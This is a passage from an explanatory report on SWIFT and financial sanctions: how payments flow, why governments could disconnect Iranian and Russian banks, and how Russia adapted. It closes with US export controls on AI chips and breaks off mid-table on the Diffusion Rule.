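Suppose a Kenyan manufacturer buys a milling machine from a German company for $200,000. The buyer's bank in Nairobi and the seller's bank in Stuttgart hold no accounts with each other, but both keep dollar accounts at the same large bank in New York. The New York bank is their correspondent, meaning a bank that holds accounts for other banks and makes payments for them. The payment works as follows.

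1. The manufacturer tells its bank to pay, and the bank deducts the equivalent of $200,000 from the manufacturer's account.
2. The Nairobi bank sends the New York bank a SWIFT message with the amount, the currency, the date and the names of the payer and the recipient.
3. The New York bank subtracts $200,000 from the Nairobi bank's account and adds it to the Stuttgart bank's account.
4. The New York bank tells the Stuttgart bank by SWIFT whom the money is for, and the Stuttgart bank credits the seller.

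SWIFT carried two messages but never held the money, which moved only as entries in the banks' own books. Many payments take more steps, as *The weaponization of global payment infrastructures* (Nölke, 2022) explains. If the two banks used different correspondents in New York, the correspondents would have to settle with each other, often through an American clearing house called CHIPS. Banks with no correspondent in common may need a chain of several.

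A government can therefore stop the payment in two places. If SWIFT disconnects the Nairobi bank, the bank must send its instructions another way, such as by email or encrypted telegram. Nölke calls this very cumbersome, and the New York bank would need another way to check that an order to move $200,000 was genuine. If the US government instead blocks the Nairobi bank's account in New York, the dollars cannot move even when the message arrives. Because SWIFT is in Belgium and the most important correspondent banks are in the United States, the EU and the US typically divide the work of imposing financial sanctions, though each has some power over the other's part.

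Both measures are much less selective than an export licence. A licensing officer can refuse the milling machine and approve a tractor, but disconnecting a bank makes it hard for the bank to pay for either.

### Why banks converged on one network

Before SWIFT, banks sent payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s the First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, developed a private system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Its competitors in Europe and the United States did not want to depend on a rival, so a group of them founded SWIFT in 1973 to build their own system. They put its headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between New York and London. This history comes from Farrell and Newman's article *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), which uses SWIFT as one of its two main cases.

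A shared network spares banks from setting up a separate link with every other bank. Linking *n* banks directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, so the roughly 500 firms that used SWIFT in 1977, the year of its first message, would have needed about 125,000. With SWIFT, each firm needed only one. By 2016 SWIFT had some 11,000 users in more than 200 countries, and linking them all directly would have taken about 60 million connections.

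Each new member also made the network more useful to the others and harder to leave. A competitor could charge half as much and still attract few banks, because a bank gains little from a network until the banks it pays have joined, and those banks would wait for the same reason.

European regulators added to SWIFT's reach. SWIFT had refused to admit the French postal service, La Poste, saying it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly in international payment messages and had to give open access. SWIFT then changed its membership rules. According to figures Nölke cites, SWIFT carried the instructions for more than 90 per cent of the $140 trillion that moved across borders in 2020.

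### Owners, laws and overseers

The users own the cooperative, which now writes its name Swift. It allots shares by how much each member pays for its messaging services, and each share carries one vote. National groups of shareholders have traditionally proposed the 25 directors. The six countries with the most shares could propose two each, the next ten could propose one each, and the rest together could propose up to three. Sixteen countries could thus fill 22 of the 25 seats.

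In February 2025, SWIFT's general counsel described it to a Belgian parliamentary committee as a politically neutral public good, according to the committee's report, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Vermeersch and Piedboeuf, 2025). SWIFT is neutral in the sense that it does not choose sides itself, but as a Belgian company it must obey Belgian and EU law, whatever its shareholders in other countries would prefer. Its operations in the United States have also given American authorities a way to compel it.

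Central banks have overseen SWIFT since 1998, because a failure of the network could disrupt payments worldwide. The National Bank of Belgium leads this work with the other G10 central banks and the European Central Bank. *Swift cooperative oversight group operational risks high-level expectations (HLE)*, a Financial Forum article by the Belgian official in charge, lists five things they expect of SWIFT. These expectations cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users, but not which banks may connect.

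For most of this time the overseers relied on persuasion. A Belgian law of May 2025 keeps the same group of central banks as overseers but makes their requirements enforceable (Goret and de Guzman 2025, *the 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report*). The law also gives the National Bank of Belgium more power to demand information and sets rules for SWIFT's board. SWIFT's shareholders approved the members of a new supervisory board in June 2026, and regulators were due to decide on them in October (Swift, *Supervisory Board Nominations*).

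### From refusal to subpoena

Governments took an interest in SWIFT's records before they took an interest in its power to exclude banks. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records to trace illicit payments. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the sending and receiving banks. Lenny Schrank, a former head of SWIFT, later recalled that this was when its managers "first began to think the unthinkable", that authorities might want its data.

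After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could legally compel SWIFT to hand over records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data at a centre in Virginia, which made the demand especially hard to resist. The Treasury used administrative subpoenas, which a government department issues itself. In June 2006, when newspapers revealed the programme, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data* reported that the subpoenas were secret and that no judge or grand jury reviewed them. The records were valuable because, as Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Terrorist Finance Program's Access to Information* (2006) notes, they held the names, addresses and account numbers of those who sent and received international transfers.

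SWIFT admitted that it had been supplying data since shortly after the attacks. SWIFT's *Compliance with subpoenas is legal, limited, targeted, protected, audited and overseen* stated that the subpoenas covered only a limited set of data, and that the company had to balance its users' confidentiality against its legal obligations in the countries where it operated. The central banks had little to offer customers who felt betrayed. Within days, the National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) explained that the central banks oversaw SWIFT to protect financial stability.

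### The agreement with the European Union

The disclosure created a legal problem in Europe. A 1995 EU directive restricted what companies could do with personal data, and the Treasury had been reading records that originated in the EU. After talks with European officials, the Treasury made written commitments on 28 June 2007 about how it would handle the data. Belgium's privacy commission concluded in December 2008 that SWIFT was complying with Belgian data protection law. Two months later, the European Commission found that the Treasury had respected the safeguards from the start.

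The two sides then negotiated an agreement, which took effect on 1 August 2010. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* explains how it works. When the Treasury wants data stored in the EU, it sends a copy of its request to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request identifies the data clearly, is narrowly drawn and shows why the data is needed. The request may not cover ordinary euro transfers within Europe's single payments area. Once Europol approves the request, SWIFT sends the data to Washington.

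Before each search of the data, American analysts must show existing evidence that links the person being searched for to terrorism. Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can block a search. The Treasury deletes the data after five years. It sees only completed payments, so it cannot use the programme to stop one in progress.

The agreement also forbids searches for any purpose other than counter-terrorism, and the Treasury names counter-proliferation as one of the excluded purposes. An official who suspects a company of buying centrifuge parts therefore cannot use these records to follow its payments unless the case also involves terrorism. SWIFT's records might have been very useful for enforcing export controls, but ruling out that use was a condition of European consent.

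The Treasury, which runs the programme, says it had shared more than 160,930 leads with European governments by the end of 2022. That figure doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, but an independent reviewer appointed by the EU concluded that the leads had been instrumental in preventing several. Farrell and Newman think this sharing largely explains why Europe acquiesced. The leading parties in EU politics protested at first but quietly approved of the surveillance as long as they received some of the results.

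### The first demands to disconnect banks

The next demand was that SWIFT exclude Iranian banks. United Against Nuclear Iran, an American campaign group whose leaders included the former diplomats Richard Holbrooke and Dennis Ross, wrote to SWIFT in January 2012, accusing Iran of using the network to finance its nuclear weapons programme, terrorism and repression. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted a text that would let the government impose sanctions on SWIFT itself if it went on serving Iranian banks. In March the EU passed a regulation requiring SWIFT to disconnect them.

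The EU and the United States agreed not to search SWIFT's records for signs of weapons proliferation. Less than two years later, they were using access to the network to put pressure on a nuclear programme, which required a list of banks but no information from the messages.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman use this history to explain when a state can turn an economic network into a weapon. Their theory starts with the structure of networks, which consist of nodes, such as banks, and the ties between them. In many networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have far more ties than the rest.

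Several processes produce hubs without anyone planning them. One is preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to nodes that already have many ties. In a simple version, the chance of choosing a node is proportional to its number of existing ties. If one bank has three ties and three others have one each, a newcomer links to the first with probability 3/6 and to each of the others with probability 1/6. The first bank is therefore likely to widen its lead. Network effects, like those that drew banks to SWIFT, also produce hubs. So does learning, because participants at a hub learn more about what is going on, and others connect to them to share that knowledge.

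The resulting hubs are hard to replace and mostly in rich countries, especially the United States, whose companies led those industries when the networks were forming. A government with power over a hub can exploit it in two ways.

Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everyone. A state that can read the traffic through a hub learns about its adversaries and about third parties who deal with them. The Treasury's subpoenas are an example. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which the state limits or penalises others' use of the hub, as the United States and the EU did with Iranian banks. Neither idea is new. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's communication cables and planned to use them to disrupt its enemies' economies.

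This power differs from that of a large market. If the United States and the EU had been able to close only their own markets to Iran, Iranian banks could more easily have found partners elsewhere.

A state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction, meaning physical or legal control over the hub, and institutions able to exercise that control, such as an agency with the legal power to issue orders. Farrell and Newman compare several combinations of jurisdiction and institutions.

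| State and network | Jurisdiction | Institutions | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SWIFT | Partial: a data centre in Virginia and the threat of sanctions | Strong: a Treasury sanctions office and laws passed after 2001 | Read messages; cut off banks with EU support |
| EU, SWIFT | Strong: the headquarters | Weak: divided financial regulation, and sanctions that need unanimity | Cut off banks when all members agreed, under American pressure |
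| United States, internet | Strong: major companies, cables and data centres | Strong for surveillance, weak for exclusion | Read traffic, but not cut others off |
| Any state, oil market | None: too many sellers and routes | – | Neither |

SWIFT's history supports the second condition. The network was already important in 1992, but the body that asked for its data then could not compel it to comply, whereas the Treasury could in 2001. The comparison is imperfect because the September 11 attacks also made a refusal much harder to defend.

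Belgium offers another hint that hosting a hub is not enough. In January 2025, a Belgian member of parliament said that SWIFT had refused a request for information on transactions involving Russia during the war in Ukraine. The parliamentary report does not record who made the request or on what legal basis.

### How well the theory holds up

Liberal scholars of international relations had expected economic networks to spread power more evenly. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that dependence usually runs both ways, that there are several possible hubs, and that imbalances shrink as others fill the gaps. Anne-Marie Slaughter pictured a web with many paths between any two points, in which states gain influence by working with others. Farrell and Newman reply that the main networks have become more centralised. SWIFT's growth supports their claim, as does the internet, which became more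 centralised even though its designers built it to route around blockages. Farrell and Newman acknowledge that China has excluded the big American internet companies and built its own, but say small states and liberal democracies would find this far harder.

The evidence is weaker on why a state holds back. The United States did not use the internet to cut off its rivals, and Farrell and Newman attribute this partly to missing institutions. But successive American governments also believed that an open internet served their interests and those of American companies. A government that does not want a power has little reason to create an agency to use it, so the two explanations cannot be separated in this case. They describe their two case studies as a check on whether their theory is plausible.

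The theory also fits poorly with what happened in 2018. Farrell and Newman thought the United States might have struggled to act in 2012 if Europe had been united in opposition, since SWIFT is in Europe. Yet SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks again in 2018 under the threat of American sanctions, although the EU objected. American power over SWIFT evidently does not depend only on SWIFT's location.

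The power of American financial sanctions rests largely on the dollar. Nölke considers the most powerful financial weapon to be secondary sanctions, which threaten foreign banks with large fines or the loss of access to the American financial system if they deal with a target. The French bank BNP Paribas paid about $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions. On this view, SWIFT is the best-known part of the system but not the most important. This is still largely consistent with the theory that states gain power by controlling network hubs, because dollar payments also clear through a few hubs under American jurisdiction.

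The most practical objection is that states lose this power by using it. Nölke argues that Western governments must choose between treating SWIFT as a public good and using it as a weapon, because each use as a weapon gives other countries a reason to build alternatives. He suggests they could promise to stop after the war in Ukraine. Other countries would find that promise hard to trust, since a later government could break it in a new crisis.

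Farrell and Newman accept much of this. They expect states to stay in a network only while its benefits exceed its costs, and targets to look for ways out. They differ from the more alarmed critics mainly in expecting change to be slower, because an alternative network is worth little to any bank until thousands have joined. China's own payment system, which opened in 2015, had about 1,300 participants by 2022 and still sent most of its cross-border messages through SWIFT. They think the greater danger to American power is that European allies will leave, because the Europeans, unlike most targets of sanctions, already control important hubs or could credibly build their own.

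## Cutting Iran and Russia off from SWIFT

SWIFT first disconnected a country's banks in March 2012, when it cut off much of Iran's banking system. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 and began disconnecting Russian ones in 2022. Each time, the country also faced other financial sanctions, some of them probably more damaging, so a fall in its trade does not by itself show how much losing SWIFT contributed. The best evidence of SWIFT's effect comes from Russia, because the EU at first had only some Russian banks disconnected.

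### Iran, 2012–16

SWIFT gave way to the campaign in Washington before any law required it to, saying on 17 February 2012 that it was ready to block Iranian banks (Reuters, 2012). On 15 March the EU's member governments passed Decision 2012/152/CFSP, which banned "specialised financial messaging services" for Iranian banks already under EU sanctions. Regulation 267/2012 then wrote the ban into EU law. SWIFT cut the connections on 17 March. Its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks*.

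The ban covered Iran's central bank and large commercial banks such as Bank Melli and Bank Tejarat. Counts of the institutions affected range from 24, in Nölke's paper, to as many as 30, in domain-b's *EU blocks payment gateway for Iran* (2012). The disconnection blocked transfers to these banks wherever the payer and the recipient were, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out in *EU implements strengthened Iran sanctions*. Iranian banks that the EU had not listed stayed connected. Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 affiliated institutions had used SWIFT for about 2 million international payments in 2010.

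The EU had little need to exempt energy payments, because it had decided in January to ban imports of Iranian oil. Mondaq's *EU decision leads to SWIFT disconnect of Iranian financial institutions* explains that the EU also froze the Iranian central bank's assets at the same time. Iran therefore faced an oil embargo, an asset freeze and the loss of SWIFT within eight weeks, while the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran. Reuters' *Iranian banks reconnected to global payments network* (2016) says that exclusion from SWIFT severely damaged Iran's foreign trade, but it gives no figures, and the measures came too close together to separate their effects cleanly.

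The listed banks could still try to send instructions by other means. A SWIFT spokesperson told the energy newsletter MEES in 2013 that the alternatives were slower and less convenient, and that the company knew of no specific cases. Traders could also pay in gold, though Regulation 267/2012 restricted this by banning trade in gold and diamonds with the Iranian government.

Iran regained access by meeting a stated condition. Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, the EU would lift the messaging ban once the IAEA had verified that Iran had carried out its nuclear commitments (Swift 2016). The ban ended in January 2016, and by mid-February SWIFT had reconnected a number of Iranian banks. Disconnection and the loss of oil sales both put pressure on Iran before the deal, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

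### Iran again, without a European law

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored its remaining sanctions that November. The EU stayed in the deal and did not pass a new ban on financial messaging, but SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks that November.

Swift calls the 2018 disconnection regrettable and says it acted to protect the stability and integrity of the global financial system. Its account does not name the banks or mention the threat of American sanctions, which explains the decision much better. The account also lists the times Swift has disconnected banks for sanctions purposes, but leaves out 2018. Elsewhere on the same page, Swift says it has no authority to make sanctions decisions, but no EU law required this one.

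The United States let eight buyers, including China and India, keep importing Iranian oil for six months. This exempted the purchases from American penalties but did not reconnect the suspended banks to SWIFT.

The effect of the suspension is even harder to isolate than in 2012, because a European bank with a working SWIFT link to Tehran would still have risked losing its access to dollars by using it. In 2019, ten European countries, including France, Germany and the UK, set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, called INSTEX. According to Trade Finance Global, a trade publication, it was confined to humanitarian trade. Its narrow scope suggests that the loss of SWIFT messaging was not the main obstacle, since European governments could give companies another way to settle their accounts with Iran but could not protect them from the US Treasury.

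The 2018 suspension also made SWIFT access a weaker incentive in negotiations. Iran had met the EU's condition but kept its access for less than three years. A later target offered the same bargain would have to consider whether the EU could keep its side.

### Russia: from ten banks to more than a hundred

The US government proposed cutting Russia off after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but SWIFT did not agree. Within a week of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the EU published a ban on messaging services for seven banks. The largest was VTB, Russia's second-biggest bank.

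The first round left out Sberbank, which held about a third of Russian banking assets, because the EU worried about energy payments. The EU added Sberbank in June but left out Gazprombank, the third-largest bank, so that Europeans could pay for the oil and gas they were still buying. SWIFT also disconnected some Belarusian banks.

| Date | EU measure | Russian banks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2022 | Messaging ban (Regulation 2022/345) | 7, including VTB |
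| 14 June 2022 | Messaging ban (Regulation 2022/879) | 3 more, including Sberbank |
| March and July 2025 | Further disconnections; in July the messaging ban became a transaction ban (Regulation 2025/1494) | Additional banks |
| 23 July 2026 | Transaction ban (Regulation 2026/1848) | 33 more, for a total of over 100 |
| 16 November 2026 | Asset freeze | Nearly 50 banks and financial institutions |
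| 23 November 2026 | Transaction ban, proposed | About 60 more |

The three kinds of measure differ in strength. A messaging ban only stops companies such as SWIFT from serving a bank. A transaction ban forbids everyone under EU jurisdiction to do any business with the bank, including messaging. An asset freeze blocks the bank's funds in the EU and forbids anyone there to make money available to it. The package of July 2026 used both transaction bans and asset freezes, with freezes on 94 banks and major financial institutions, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026).

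After the November freezes, which Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026) describes, the EU's diplomatic service said that EU sanctions covered nearly all major Russian banks. A week later the Commission presented its 22nd sanctions package, which member governments still have to approve. According to Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that all of the roughly 60 banks in the package would be cut off from SWIFT.

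Most of these measures added to other sanctions. In the first days of the war, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Sberbank lost its correspondent accounts in the United States in April 2022, two months before it lost access to SWIFT, so during those months it could still send SWIFT messages but could not clear dollars there. In December 2023 the United States began threatening foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. In October 2025 it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's largest oil companies. The policy website Re: Russia calls this a turning point for President Trump, whose administration had until then weakened the belief that Washington would punish violators.

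### What disconnection did on its own

Two studies use the fact that the EU did not treat all Russian banks alike. Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch (2024), in *The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data*, studied payments in TARGET2, the system through which banks settled large euro payments until March 2023. They compared the daily flows of sanctioned and unsanctioned Russian banks before and after each measure. The comparison therefore excludes the effects of anything that hit all Russian banks on a given day, such as a fall in the rouble.

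The milder sanctions of 2014, which mainly stopped Russian banks from raising money in the EU, reduced incoming payments by 59 per cent and outgoing ones by 50 per cent. The sanctions of 2022 reduced both by about 92 per cent. Because the measures varied between banks and over time, Drott and colleagues could also estimate the effect of each one separately. Disconnection from SWIFT had the largest effect, reducing payments in each direction by 99.9 per cent. Payments had already fallen by about 99 per cent between the announcement and the date it took effect, so the banks' partners had almost entirely stopped exchanging payments with them before they were disconnected.

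These figures show that a disconnected bank practically stopped making euro payments, but its customers could have kept trading by moving to another bank or currency.

Jiao and Wei, in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade*, used Russian customs records of individual shipments, which for 2016 and 2017 also name the bank that handled the payment. Nearly 90 per cent of firms used a single bank for their trade with a given country. Jiao and Wei assigned each firm to its main bank in 2017 and tracked its trade from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared firms whose banks lost SWIFT with firms whose banks did not, looking at trade in the same product, with the same country, in the same month. An export control on, say, German lathes affects both groups alike, so it should not change the result.

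They ran the same comparison for customers of the Western banks operating in Russia. Many of these banks announced in March 2022 that they would leave, although their governments had not ordered them to. The table gives the percentage changes implied by the estimates.

| Change in trade, relative to customers of other banks | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to the West | Exports elsewhere |
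|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnections of March 2022 | −24% | −8% | −19% | 0% |
| Disconnections of June 2022 | −37% | +6% | −17% | −7% |
| Western banks' withdrawal | −49% | −27% | −23% | −13% |

Disconnection clearly reduced trade with the West, but its effect on other trade was small and mixed. Exports to India were an exception. Those by customers of the banks disconnected in June fell by 61 per cent relative to those of other firms. According to the paper's abstract, financial sanctions significantly reduced trade with non-Western countries too, but for imports that conclusion is based mostly on the effect of Western banks' withdrawal.

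The losses came mainly from firms that stopped trading. The second round reduced the number of importing firms by 13 per cent and the number of exporting firms by 8 per cent, while firms that kept trading were much less affected.

Adding up Jiao and Wei's dollar estimates for all of Russia's partners, the two rounds of disconnection cost it about $26 billion a year in imports, and the Western banks' withdrawal about $40 billion. The second figure is more believable because the effect depended on how far a bank really withdrew. Imports fell by 42 per cent among customers of Western banks that shrank in Russia relative to the banking sector, but by only 11 per cent among customers of those that grew. (J.P. Morgan, which had announced that it was leaving, more than quadrupled its assets there in rouble terms.)

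The dollar totals could still be far from the true figures, because the method compares one group of firms with another. Suppose two importers each buy 100 machines a year, and only the first one's bank loses access to SWIFT. The first importer's purchases fall to 80, and the second takes over the lost customers and buys 120. The method would show a fall of a third, since 80 is a third less than 120, even though Russia still imports 200 machines in total.

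Some firms will have changed banks between 2017 and the war, so the study counts them in the wrong group. This error works in the other direction, making the two groups look more alike than they were. About 91 per cent of firms kept the same main bank from early 2016 to early 2017. At that rate, only about 63 per cent would still have had their 2017 bank five years later.

Neither study can show what disconnection did to the Russian economy as a whole. The European Commission reports that EU exports to Russia were 66 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2021, and EU imports from Russia 83 per cent lower. It also reports that Russian output shrank by 0.2 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, though it was still forecasting growth of 1.3 per cent for the year. These figures reflect all the sanctions together, as well as the costs of the war.

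### Machinery and electronics through third countries

Cutting banks off from SWIFT affects technology imports only indirectly, by making them harder to pay for. A Turkish dealer can buy a German machine tool in euros through its own bank, which is still on SWIFT, and resell it to a Russian factory for yuan. Neither payment requires the factory's bank to have a SWIFT connection. Stopping that sale requires export controls and officials who check where the dealer's machines end up.

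*Re: Russia* reports that companies in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates sharply increased their deliveries of machinery, electronics and car parts to Russia in 2022 and 2023, largely by re-exporting goods from the EU. Armenia's exports to Russia rose by more than 38 per cent in 2023, mainly for the same reason. The Russian government helped this trade by allowing companies to import more than a thousand lines of goods, including electronics, without the brand owners' consent.

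Jiao and Wei estimate that, relative to other importers, former customers of the Western banks bought 39 per cent more from Turkey after the invasion. Russia also replaced many Western goods with Chinese ones, especially machinery and electrical equipment. China's share of Russia's imports rose from around 20 per cent in 2019 to about half in 2023, while the EU's share fell from over 35 per cent to under 20 per cent.

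The remaining effect was on price and quality. The Commission says sanctions have made key technologies "harder, more expensive, and of lower quality" for Russia to obtain. It has an interest in saying so and gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because every intermediary takes a margin and a Chinese substitute may be a worse machine. Re: Russia doubts that sanctions have stopped the trade, but it also expects Russia to fall behind technologically.

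Financial and trade sanctions seem to strengthen each other. Jiao and Wei find that where both applied, Russian trade with the West fell by more than their separate effects would predict. They suggest that a company has less reason to look for a way around an export ban if it would have trouble getting paid anyway.

The EU has responded by adding the intermediaries to its control lists. In July 2026 it put 51 more companies and organisations under stricter export rules, 27 of them outside Russia, including 14 in China and Hong Kong and 4 in Turkey. It also banned exports of certain metal powders and drone parts, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). On 25 November it restricted trade with another 15 Russian entities linked to the arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

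### SPFS and CIPS

Russia began building its own messaging network, the System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS), after the 2014 threats to cut it off from SWIFT. SPFS works much like SWIFT, but the Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted before the war that it ran only during weekday working hours and could not carry messages larger than 20 kilobytes.

SPFS is now compulsory for financial institutions inside Russia, so losing SWIFT no longer threatens payments between Russian banks. It has grown slowly abroad. It had 557 member organisations from 20 countries in January 2024 and 584 from 24 countries in April 2025, compared with more than 11,000 on SWIFT. Russia and Iran linked their systems in early 2025, which Re: Russia considers more useful to Iran than to Russia. Foreign banks also risk EU sanctions if they use SPFS. In July 2026 the EU added a bank in Kyrgyzstan to its transaction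 ban because of services linked to the system.

China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) carries messages, as SPFS does, but also clears and settles payments in yuan. It is therefore closer to the American clearing house CHIPS than to SWIFT. By mid-2023 about 30 Russian banks had joined, but none as direct participants, so each has to send its payments through a Chinese bank that participates directly.

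CIPS relied on SWIFT for most of its cross-border messages in 2022, but Nölke notes that banks can use CIPS without SWIFT if they install the necessary software. A disconnected Russian bank would have to do that or find another secure link to its Chinese partner. If China itself lost access to SWIFT, it could therefore keep yuan payments going, but at first probably only with banks that had prepared.

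Access to CIPS also depends on Chinese banks being willing to deal with Russia. Re: Russia reports that the big state banks generally are not, and that smaller ones ask for complex collateral or high fees. The big banks probably stay away because they have the most to lose from American penalties. In this way, the dollar's power limits Russia's use of a payment system that neither the United States nor the EU controls.

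### Trade in yuan, roubles and crypto

Russia's most effective substitutes have been other currencies and arrangements that avoid cross-border payments. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from less than 1 per cent to 16 per cent during 2022, and by December 2023 it was 35 to 37 per cent for both exports and imports. In 2025 about 55 per cent of trade payments were in roubles, 30 per cent in the yuan and similar currencies, and 15 per cent or less in the dollar, the euro and other Western currencies.

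Jiao and Wei find that switching to currencies such as the yuan weakened the effect of the financial sanctions on Russia's trade with non-Western countries. They find no significant role for barter, although the Russian government published a guide to it in 2024.

Much of the rouble's large share comes from netting, in which Russian exporters and importers cancel out each other's foreign payments, so the share does not show that foreigners want roubles. Suppose a Russian company sells $1 million of aluminium to a buyer in China and leaves the money there. A second Russian company wants to buy a $1 million Chinese machine. The exporter pays for the machine with its money in China, and the importer pays the exporter the equivalent in roubles in Russia. No payment crosses the border, so there is no international message to block.

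Russia's largest banks now run such schemes on a large scale. The head of the country's financial intelligence agency told President Putin that these payments take a few days and cost about as much as an ordinary SWIFT transfer. He had an incentive to present the system favourably, but Re: Russia cites an independent economist with a similar view. Netting still requires someone to pair exports with imports of roughly equal value.

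Russia uses cryptocurrency mainly to trade in sensitive goods, and authorised it for foreign trade in September 2024. The largest project is A7A5, a digital token tied to the rouble. Its Kyrgyzstan-based issuer backs it with deposits at Promsvyazbank, one of the first seven banks that SWIFT disconnected. According to the owner of the exchange behind A7A5, $89 billion moved through cryptocurrencies in the first ten months of 2025, $68 billion of it in A7A5. If the full $89 billion had paid for goods, it would equal, at an annual rate, about 15 per cent of Russia's foreign trade, but some of it was surely Russians moving their savings abroad.

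These channels carry more than $700 billion of trade a year, but Re: Russia argues that they help Russia survive without really replacing what it lost. They give it no access to foreign investment or credit. A long chain of intermediaries can break at any link, and Russian exporters have to sell at a discount to the few countries that will buy. China is now Russia's main customer, machinery supplier and payments hub, so a change in Chinese policy could do more damage than any new European sanctions package.

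### Does use wear the tool out?

Nölke argues that China and India also took the disconnections as a reason to develop alternatives, and that China can learn from Russia's experience how to withstand the same treatment in a crisis over Taiwan. He expects the most serious challenge to come from central bank digital currencies, which are electronic money issued by a state, because linked systems could bypass both SWIFT and the correspondent banks.

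Some of the evidence for erosion is weaker than it looks. Nölke notes that the dollar's share of international reserves fell from 71 per cent in 1999 to 59 per cent in 2021. That fall began 13 years before SWIFT first disconnected anyone and came before the measures against Russia, so it must have had other causes.

*Will Central Bank Digital Currencies Revolutionize Global Finance?* (Tan, 2025) argues instead that large-scale use of such currencies in major economies is unlikely within ten years. To pay each other directly, countries would have to share a record of transactions or connect their systems, and few central banks would accept the loss of control. The most advanced project, mBridge, would link only China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. SWIFT has also become faster, and 90 per cent of its cross-border payments now reach the receiving bank within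 an hour. Tan expects that China would pay a Russian company through CIPS rather than risk American penalties by trying a digital currency.

Tan argues persuasively that SWIFT is unlikely to be replaced worldwide, but a country under sanctions only needs a way to pay a few important partners. Russia found several within about two years, none of which had to attract thousands of banks. Cutting a country off from SWIFT can therefore lose much of its force against that country even while SWIFT remains as dominant as ever.

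How fast that happens depends heavily on who is willing to help. Russia had China, a neighbour with a large manufacturing sector, its own currency and clearing system, and no wish to join the sanctions. Russia also had time, because the EU disconnected ten banks in 2022 and took until 2026 to extend its bans to more than a hundred. The EU started small partly because of the energy exemptions, which spared Europe a sudden loss of fuel but also left Russian companies with connected banks they could switch to while they worked out how to do without SWIFT.

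## United States controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most powerful chips for training and running AI models. It could act without waiting for a supplier group to agree because one American company, Nvidia, designs most of these chips, and the US government also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the controls are less about semiconductors than about limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build advanced AI.

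The government has rewritten the rules several times. Some revisions closed gaps that chip designers and Chinese buyers had found, and others came after officials changed their minds.

### Chips designed to miss the threshold

The United States rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts half as much, so the result is the same.

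The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the scale now called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The speed of data exchange matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower connection. It later did the same with the H100, creating the H800. Both versions calculated as fast as the originals.

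The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) dropped the limit on connection speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from replacing one controlled chip with several small uncontrolled ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size.

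| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

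The H20 had a low TPP but was good at inference, or running a model after training. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip reads its memory, which TPP does not measure, than on how fast it calculates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the H20 ran inference 20 per cent faster than the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Inference has also become more important to improving models, so the threshold missed a growing share of what it was meant to control.

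### The Diffusion Rule's three tiers

A Chinese company could also look for chips in other countries. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers.

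| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
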